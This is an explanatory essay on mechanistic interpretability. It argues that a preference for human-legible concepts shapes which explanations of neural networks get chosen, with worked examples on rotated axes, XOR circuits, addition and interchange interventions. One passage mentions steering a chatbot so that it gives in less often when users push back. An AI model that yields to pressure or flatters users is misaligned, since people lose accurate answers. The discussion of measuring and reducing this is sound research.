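# Human legibility as a hidden preference in choosing explanations of neural networks

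## What counts as an explanation of a neural network, and where do human concepts enter?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers design the procedure that sets these numbers during training, but nobody writes the steps by which the trained network turns a photograph into a label or a question into an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those steps. Researchers record a network's internal states, change them, observe the effect on the output, and propose explanations, such as that one part detects curves and another copies an earlier word.

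When several explanations fit the same measurements, researchers tend to keep the one that uses concepts people already have, such as a named variable, a textbook algorithm or a detector for one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's methods as "largely human-centric" and adds that concepts which matter to a network but match no human category remain underexplored. The preference can be reasonable, since people have to use the explanation. But it often goes unstated, and then readers can't tell how much of an explanation the measurements required and how much came from a preference for familiar concepts.

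### Activations, features and circuits

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron is one coordinate of that space. Some neurons respond to a single nameable thing, like the curve detectors in image networks, and researchers call these monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars.

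Polysemantic neurons led researchers towards a different unit, the feature. The word usually means a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. But the word is used loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four internal objects that are called features: neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes of a circuit.

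A space with n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them. This result comes from toy networks, and how far it applies to large ones is not yet established.

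If features overlap like this, somebody has to pull them apart again. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero; a decoder adds up the matching directions to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

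L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Researchers usually fix the dictionary directions at length one. Without that constraint, training could shrink every coefficient and lengthen every direction to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Meaning comes in afterwards, when a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

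A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher thinks produces a behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated patterns. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) find an earlier "A" and others pick up what followed it.

Researchers test such claims by intervening. In ablation, they remove a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and see how the output changes. In patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, they might scramble a prompt with noise so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the clean activation at one layer at a time until the right answer returns. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the activations to change the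 output. To make a chatbot give in less often when users push back, researchers can average the difference in activations between texts that maintain a position and texts that abandon it, then add that difference while the model writes. An interchange intervention is a stricter version of patching that tests whether the network follows a whole candidate algorithm.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and legibility

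Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, as tested on the network's outputs and under interventions like those above. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the term much of its current meaning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They complained that in most papers of the time, researchers didn't say which of the two they were evaluating.

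An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful to the model. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce convincing reasons, but they may not reflect how the classifier decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected the classifier's reasoning. So better user performance isn't evidence of faithfulness. Human ratings aren't either, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation.

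Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation is an approximation and will fail on some inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies both points to a newer kind of explanation, descriptions of activations in ordinary language, and requires that any check be able to refute the description. For example, a method that gives the same output after the network's weights are randomised can't explain anything about that network.

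Explanations also differ in legibility, which is how easily a person can read, name and reason with them. This is closer to readability, which Jacovi and Goldberg list separately, than to plausibility. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. That explanation is easy to follow, but someone who expected the models to use fins and scales might well find it implausible.

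Legibility is also easy to confuse with simplicity, and this confusion is more harmful because simplicity sounds like a neutral scientific virtue. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (sums that wrap round, as on a clock face). Its method used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. The mathematics is compact, but a person looking at it as columns of activations would see nothing familiar. An explanation can also be legible without being simple. An SAE dictionary can hold millions of features, each with a short English label, so every entry is readable but the whole dictionary is far too long to be simple.

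Researchers can measure simplicity without human judgement by counting parameters, active features or the symbols in a description. But the length of a description depends on the vocabulary used to write it. If that vocabulary consists of human concepts, a rule that favours the shortest description will also favour the legible one, so the rule contains a hidden preference for legibility.

### "Human-understandable" as part of the definition

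Much of the literature presents human legibility as part of what the field produces. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability to a 2021 paper that compared the work to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". A 2024 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used the phrase "human-understandable mechanisms". Bereska and Gavves write of "human-understandable algorithms and concepts", and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as translating inner computations into human-understandable algorithms. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, but many researchers work on the assumption that networks implement algorithms with some human-understandable description.

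The same requirement appears in how some papers use the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues are more careful, defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. Oddly, a few paragraphs later they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts.

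Some researchers don't require features or explanations to match human concepts. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as human-understandable properties but decided against it because AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They instead called a property a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves, despite their own definition of the field, argue for treating features as independent components of the model whether or not they match human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, which can include knowledge that is hard to put into words.

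The definition of mechanistic interpretability affects which explanations are considered. A decomposition divides a network's computation into parts. Suppose an "alien" decomposition passes every test of faithfulness, but its parts match no human concept. If mechanistic interpretability has to produce something humans can understand, this decomposition is excluded however well it predicts the network, but under the definition that Sharkey and colleagues use, it is a serious candidate.

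One reasonable defence of choosing the more legible explanation is that a network has no single true decomposition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and on this view decompositions of networks are likewise tools whose worth depends on the purpose. I think this is right, but it supports choosing legible explanations less than it may seem to.

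The argument supports choosing a legible decomposition when legibility serves the purpose, but not the further claim that the network computes with exactly those parts.

### Three points of entry

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. During this process, a preference for legibility can influence which candidate explanations researchers try, which one they keep, and what they name it.

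Researchers choose candidate explanations before they test any. In what Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, researchers start from a list of concepts and look for components that match, often with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the network's activations. The list can only include concepts that people already have. Starting from the network's own components reduces this problem, but the method still limits what researchers can find. For example, a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds only directions in activation space. Later tests can't correct an omission, because they only compare the candidates already proposed.

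Two explanations of a network can also meet the same criteria equally well. Barez and colleagues point out that one can describe the same circuit in terms of attention routing or of low-rank decomposition (breaking a large matrix into a few simple pieces), and that the choice depends on subjective priorities. SAEs raise the same difficulty because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes, their features are not a unique decomposition of the activity. Legibility is one of several further criteria that can break such a tie, but if a paper reports only the chosen explanation, its readers can't tell that there was a tie.

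Names cause a subtler problem, because readers will reason from a name even when it is wrong. Barez and colleagues use the example of a "borzoi detector". Williams and colleagues would distinguish the vehicle, which is the direction or neuron inside the network, from the content, which is what the vehicle represents. Interventions may leave little doubt that the direction affects the output even though the label "borzoi" is wrong. The direction might respond to any thin, long-nosed dog, or to borzois together with some texture that has no name.

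### A worked example: rotated axes

Suppose that an image network has two activations, x and y, where x is high when the picture contains a cat and y is high when it contains a car. Now define another pair:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees. It loses no information, because x = (u + v)/√2 and y = (u − v)/√2, and it preserves distances, because u² + v² = x² + y². If a later layer computes a weighted sum ax + by, that sum equals ((a + b)/√2)u + ((a − b)/√2)v. For a network that only took weighted sums, the two accounts would give identical predictions on every input and under every intervention.

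| Picture | x, y | u, v | Sum of sizes, x and y | Sum of sizes, u and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Car only | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

Elhage and colleagues use this case, and remark that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures. Part of that impression surely comes from English, which has a word for each of the first two. The rotated pair seems a little less strange if u is called "how much cat or car there is" and v is called "more cat than car". Showing that the network itself treats the pairs differently requires evidence that doesn't depend on which directions have English names.

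The architecture can make one set of coordinates special, because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This function is commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying ReLU to x = 1 and y = −1 gives 1 and 0. In the rotated coordinates, the same point is u = 0 and v = 1.41. Applying ReLU to these changes neither, so the point stays at x = 1 and y = −1. The result therefore depends on which pair of coordinates the function acts on, and researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) introduces a test for whether activations cluster around the privileged directions after training, and attributes the special status of the neuron axes entirely to the form of the activation function.

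This evidence can count against the legible pair. If ReLU acts on u and v, the architecture privileges those coordinates, and the preference for "cat" and "car" comes from the reader. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and polysemantic neurons are common even where the basis is privileged.

Other parts of a network have no such axes. One is the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, adds its output. Elhage and colleagues make the same argument for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix M, and applying the inverse of M to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different axes. Only the coordinate axes are arbitrary, however. A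 later neuron may still respond to the cat direction and ignore the car direction, wherever the two point. Researchers could check by changing x alone, then y alone, and measuring that neuron's response. If only x changes the response, the account in x and y needs one variable where the account in u and v needs two.

The statistics of the data offer another kind of evidence, and the table's last two columns show how an SAE would use it. Both pairs reconstruct the activations perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty can distinguish them. When cats and cars rarely appear in the same picture, x and y have the lower penalty. If every picture contained both equally, u and v would have the lower penalty, and the SAE would learn a single "cat plus car" feature. The penalty therefore depends on what occurs together in the data, which often matches what people have words for but doesn't have to. It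 also doesn't show how later layers use the information.

Researchers can also train several networks separately and check whether they arrive at the same axes. As a control, they need to rotate one network's coordinates at random, which leaves the geometry intact, and see whether the match gets worse. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) did this with image networks and found that networks with different random starting weights tend to converge on similar, though not identical, axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives more reason for doubt. A coarser measure had suggested that separately trained networks are the same except for the order of their neurons, but that similarity disappeared in a neuron-by-neuron comparison. The paper also proposes a more direct test, in which researchers rotate a layer at random and see whether further training lets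 the later layers undo the rotation.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares language models with one another on 627 sentences, and with brain recordings from people who read the same sentences. A random rotation would leave the match unchanged if the native axes were arbitrary, and no rotation could improve the match if they were fully canonical. The paper calls the axes "partially canonical", which places them between these extremes.

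*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some convergence. It proves that two networks must agree on the axes of individual units if the task is hard enough, the networks are small enough for it, and they are similar to each other up to a linear transformation in adjacent layers. The theorems concern minimal networks, so whether they apply to a large language model depends on how close that model is to minimal. Agreement between networks would also show only that the axes aren't arbitrary, since the shared axes could be u and v just as well as "cat" and "car".

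## How many equally faithful explanations can one network have?

The cat and car axes gave two descriptions of one pair of activations. A whole computation can have many more, and a computer can list them if the network is small enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks with a handful of neurons, trained on logic gates. They wanted to know whether only one explanation passes the field's own tests. They call this property identifiability, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters the data can determine uniquely.

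### Two ways to compute XOR

Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to build it from simpler gates is the exclusion formula:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

This checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. The two-case formula instead looks for each acceptable case separately:

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

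| A, B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | Output of both formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the same output on every input, so no test of behaviour alone can tell them apart. But on input (1, 1), both intermediate values are 1 in the exclusion formula and 0 in the two-case formula.

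Interventions can expose this difference. One such test runs each formula on (1, 1) but overwrites one intermediate value with the value it takes on (0, 0). In the exclusion formula, overwriting A AND B with 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. In the two-case formula, the overwrite replaces a 0 with a 0, so the output stays the same. A researcher who knew which neurons held the intermediate values could therefore tell the formulas apart. In practice, nobody knows this beforehand, and searching for the right neurons gives each formula many chances to fit.

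### The two searches

The XOR network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two directions, each matching a way researchers study larger models.

In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. They then tried to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, by looking for a cut-off that splits its activations into a 0 group and a 1 group. A reading is consistent if translating a neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and applying the gate always gives the same value as running the network and translating the neuron's output.

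In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues started from a formula and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each mapping from neurons to formula by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For every pair of inputs, they ran the formula on one input with an intermediate value copied from the other, did the same to the matching neurons in the network, and compared the two outputs. IIA is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree. Two binary inputs give four cases, so there are sixteen pairs. A mapping is perfect if it scores 1 for every intermediate value. They counted only perfect mappings that no other mapping already contained, which they call minimal.

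The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two candidate formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with at least one for each formula. Every explanation has a perfect score on the test used to find it.

### How many of these are real rivals?

Explanations at different levels of detail don't conflict. "The network checks whether its inputs differ" is true whichever XOR formula the network uses, and neither level is the real one, as with the biologists' cells and organs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that making crude interventions requires less detail than guaranteeing performance. Explanations of different networks can also differ without conflicting. *Same behavior, different mechanism*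 (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks with perfect accuracy on parity (whether a sequence has an odd number of 1s). The smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, which could be because the networks use different mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues therefore fix both the behaviour and the type of simplification. Under those conditions, they call two explanations incompatible if the explanations describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They classify most of their explanations of the XOR network as incompatible.

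Their full listing for another XOR network of the same size shows that this definition is stricter than it sounds. One circuit in the listing has 24 readings. In twelve of them, one neuron in the first hidden layer is a NAND gate (on unless both inputs are on) and its neighbour is a NOR gate (on only when both inputs are off). In the other twelve, the two neurons swap roles. A cut-off at −0.003 makes the first neuron NAND, and a cut-off at 0.321 makes it NOR. Both cut-offs can work only if the neuron has three levels: high when no input is on, middling when one is on, and low when both are. Its neighbour follows the same pattern.

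So both neurons track *how many* inputs are on, and a description limited to 0 and 1 loses part of that information. A description with three values would cover both sets of twelve. Here, requiring familiar logic gates created some of the rival explanations that readers would then choose between by preferring familiar concepts.

The algorithm-first results for the same network also somewhat overstate the number of distinct explanations. The test rejected 52 of 56 possible XOR formulas, and none of the four survivors used A AND NOT B as an intermediate step. Two of the four were the exclusion formula, NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B), and the same formula rewritten by a standard rule of logic, NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)). Both mapped onto the same neurons, with some of the labels negated, so it seems fair to count them as one explanation.

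Some conflict remains after this pruning. In the mappings for the exclusion formula, A OR B could be computed in either of two neurons, so a claim that the network computes it only in one of them would be wrong or at least incomplete.

### Size, workload and training

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. The medians exclude networks for which the searches found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

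Training a network on more gates at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no further significant change up to six. A plausible reason is that a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity for alternative explanations. These opposing effects make it hard to extrapolate to large language models, which have far more components and also perform far more tasks.

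Training the networks to very low error only modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so having several explanations doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST images of handwritten digits. They couldn't enumerate every circuit in the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers, which have three, three, three and one neurons. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209.

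### The network as its own explanation

Perfect faithfulness is easy to achieve. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that every circuit has a trivial interpretation, which is the circuit itself. This interpretation maps every neuron and connection to itself, so it matches the circuit on every input and under every intervention, but nobody learns anything from it.

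The opposite extreme is a causal model with a single variable, which amounts to "the output is whatever the network computes from the input". Its predictions about the output are never false, because it describes nothing that happens between input and output. If faithfulness were the only standard, no other explanation could be better than these two.

Researchers therefore need to require more than faithfulness. One obvious requirement is that the explanation be smaller than the network while still specifying intermediate steps. They also need to limit how freely an alignment map can translate activations into variables, since a theorem that Sun and Toneva cite shows that unrestricted maps let almost any algorithm fit. But neither requirement involves human concepts, so a ten-part decomposition that is alien to humans could satisfy both. So the trivial interpretation doesn't show that the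 extra requirement has to be legibility.

Sun and Toneva also show that some comparisons don't need a readable explanation. They took six methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and generated 100 networks for each method. They then compared the networks' internal representations without using any description of the methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the four methods based on sorting and 0.01 between those and the two based on counting. But people wrote all six methods, so this doesn't show how well the comparison would work on an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

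### Pretrained language models

Toy logic-gate networks might have many explanations for reasons that don't apply to real models. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. Later experiments suggest that it persists, though often in a milder form.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire gave a language model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but removing a different group might have had the same effect.

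Yavuz tested this on three smaller models with two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), then repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Replacing the full group flipped the answer towards "Simba", or its equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases, and replacing random groups never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. That happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

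The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so any subset with a large enough total effect should change the answer. These subsets are therefore probably not rival algorithms, unlike the two XOR formulas. Subsets with no neurons in common were also found more often when the model had only weakly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when the preference was stronger), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and covers only neurons that Yavuz had preselected. Even so, it undermines the inference from "these neurons change the answer" to "these neurons are the mechanism".

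In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for alternative circuits. In their main task, GPT-2 has to finish sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, and both gave the right name every time. Across 20 such searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

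But choosing between two names is a fairly weak test. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. The weaker test therefore accounted for some of the differences between circuits.

Circuits with different wiring may describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, using words of different frequencies. Connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, although the circuits looked specialised for common or rare words. In the four larger models, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small models that used two separate rules, and the tests detected the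 difference.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a less comforting result by varying the analyst's choices, such as how to remove a component and how to score a circuit, rather than the words. Every option came from a published implementation. On GPT-2 small and the same name task, 7,561 combinations produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. About 48% of the combinations attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late layers, a difference that rewording cannot reconcile. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the planned combinations yielded no circuit. Still, it shows that explanations that agree across inputs under one method, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' work, may not agree across methods.

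### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the pragmatic view that having several faithful explanations doesn't matter. If one explanation lets people predict and control the network, a second that does the same doesn't undermine the first. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a related proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability work by its success on practical tasks chosen to stand in for an ultimate goal.

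This reply is persuasive when the purpose is explicit and the rival explanations have passed tests for that purpose. Suppose someone wants to turn the XOR network into an OR network, so that (1, 1) gives 1. According to the exclusion formula, disabling A AND B should work, while the two-case formula has no such part to disable. Whichever formula leads to a working edit is justified for this purpose, and the other may still be fine for predicting outputs.

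Physicists, however, can prove that their two formulations agree in general, whereas two explanations of a network are usually known to agree only on the inputs and interventions that researchers have tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which itself favours a pragmatic view, warns that explanations that fit equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. A researcher who keeps the more legible explanation because it "works" is assuming that it will also work on such data.

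Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Chen and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about choosing the simplest one. They reduced the name task to a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time by itself. Yet removing any one of those connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

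*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* helps explain why sparsity falls short. When there is too little data to tell candidate explanations apart, restricting the candidates, for example to small ones, can help. But when several pathways in the network can each produce the behaviour on their own, preferring small explanations just selects one pathway and hides the others. More targeted interventions, such as removing components together as well as one at a time, work better in that case. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out.

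## What is missed when researchers supply the candidate algorithm?

Méloux and colleagues could test 56 formulas for XOR because a gate with two inputs has few short formulas. Nobody can list every algorithm for adding three numbers, let alone for answering a question, so researchers usually write down a few that seem plausible to them and test those.

Most of these tests use the framework of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have matching effects. This is a demanding standard, but researchers can only use it to compare candidates that somebody has thought of.

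### A worked example: adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The researcher first writes a causal model, which is a list of named variables with a rule for computing each one. One candidate model computes a + b and then adds c. Another computes b + c and then adds a. Both always give the right total, so the researcher can't choose between them from the network's answers alone.

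Next, the researcher picks a place in the network where the variable a + b might be represented, such as a group of neurons in one layer. The researcher chooses two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 1, 5), and performs an interchange intervention. As in the XOR tests, the network and the algorithm each run on the base with one state copied from their run on the source, and the researcher compares the two outputs.

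In the first candidate, a + b takes its source value, 4 + 1 = 5, and c keeps its base value, 3, so the predicted output is 8. In the second, b + c takes its source value, 1 + 5 = 6, and a keeps its base value, 1, so the predicted output is 7.

| Variable swapped | Value from the source | What the base still supplies | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 5 | c = 3 | 8 |
| b + c | 6 | a = 1 | 7 |
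| c | 5 | a + b = 3 | 8 |
| a + b + c | 10 | nothing | 10 |
| a + 2b | 6 | c − b = 1 | 7 |

One pair of inputs can't show what a place in the network holds, because an output of 8 fits both a place that holds a + b and one that holds only c. Researchers therefore repeat the swap over many pairs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the candidate algorithm's. If each number runs from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs.

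The last row of the table shows a + 2b, a variable that few people would propose. A network could compute a + 2b and c − b separately, then add the results, because (a + 2b) + (c − b) = a + b + c. For this pair of inputs, swapping a + 2b gives 7, just as swapping b + c does. Other pairs can distinguish the two variables. With the source (2, 5, 1), for example, swapping b + c gives 7 and swapping a + 2b gives 13.

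A researcher who tested enough pairs would therefore find that b + c fits badly and correctly reject it. But the scores for a + b and b + c do not reveal that the answer is a + 2b. They only show which of the two candidates fits better, and low scores for both could equally mean that the researcher looked in the wrong part of the network.

### Letting a computer find the place

Networks often don't represent each variable in its own neuron. If the two neurons in the example with cat and car axes are the rotated pair, u and v, a picture of a cat gives (0.71, 0.71) and a picture of a car gives (0.71, −0.71). Swapping u from the car picture into the cat picture changes nothing, because the values are equal. Swapping v turns the whole state into that of the car picture. Neither swap changes "cat" alone. Swapping only the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) does, and it gives (0, 0), the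 state for a picture with neither a cat nor a car.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for such directions automatically. It rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. If the columns of a matrix R are the k perpendicular directions to swap, each of length one, the new state is

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base)

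Gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks, adjusts only R and leaves the network's weights fixed. It continues until the network's outputs after each swap match the candidate algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

DAS searches for where a network represents a variable, but the researcher still has to guess which variable to look for. DAS uses the candidate algorithm's predictions as its training target, so each search can only find directions for a variable the researcher has already specified.

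In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied DAS to a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to add three numbers perfectly. They tested seven candidate variables in each of its 12 layers: the three individual numbers, the three pairwise sums, and the full total. They note that infinitely many algorithms solve any such task, because one can always add useless steps.

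Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total fitted. In between, a + b fitted better than the other two pairwise sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so c isn't available when it processes b. But no partial sum was fully accurate in these layers.

The total had a perfect IIA in every layer, including the first. This doesn't show that GPT-2 had finished adding by then, because if a swap moves everything the output depends on, the output becomes the source's total whether or not the network has computed that total yet. A perfect IIA therefore shows only that a location carries enough information to determine the variable, not that the network has computed it there.

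Middling scores are harder to interpret. They may occur because a familiar variable groups together states with different effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of total cholesterol. One kind of cholesterol lowers the rate of heart disease and another raises it, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. A variable in a network can have the same problem, even if its name sounds natural.

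### Four candidates for Alpaca

An early application to a large language model shows how much can depend on the list. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters that had been released that year. They gave it two prices and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount lay between the prices. It was right 85% of the time. They wrote four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

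- The first has one yes/no variable for whether the amount is above the lower price, and leaves the rest to the output step.
- The second has two yes/no variables, one for each price.
- The third finds the midpoint of the two prices and compares the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- The fourth passes both prices along as a single "interval" variable.

They then used an extended form of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. The two models with boundary checks reached an IIA at or above Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, while the midpoint and interval models peaked at about 0.72. The gap is larger relative to a random rotation, which scored about 0.50 for the boundary models and 0.60 for the others. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task by implementing an algorithm with two interpretable yes/no variables, and found that the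 alignment held up when they changed the inputs and instructions.

This is good evidence that the boundary checks describe Alpaca better than the midpoint does. It is weaker evidence that Alpaca uses two yes/no variables, because the four candidates leave out algorithms similar to the best-performing one. For example, a network could compute (amount − lower price) × (upper price − amount) and output yes when the product is positive. Its intermediate values would be differences, not yes/no answers.

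For most swaps, the product model and the winning yes/no model make the same prediction. Their predictions differ when the base amount is above the upper price and the source amount is below the lower price. After the lower-price check is swapped, the yes/no model has two failed checks and predicts "no", while the product model has two negative numbers, whose product is positive, and predicts "yes". An average over all swaps could hide this difference, and nobody would look for it without having thought of the product model.

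This doesn't show that Alpaca multiplies anything. But the comparison can establish at most which of the four candidates fits best, and all four are methods a person might use with pencil and paper. Low scores also need careful interpretation because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the search could easily have missed an alignment that exists.

### What happens if the alignment map can be anything?

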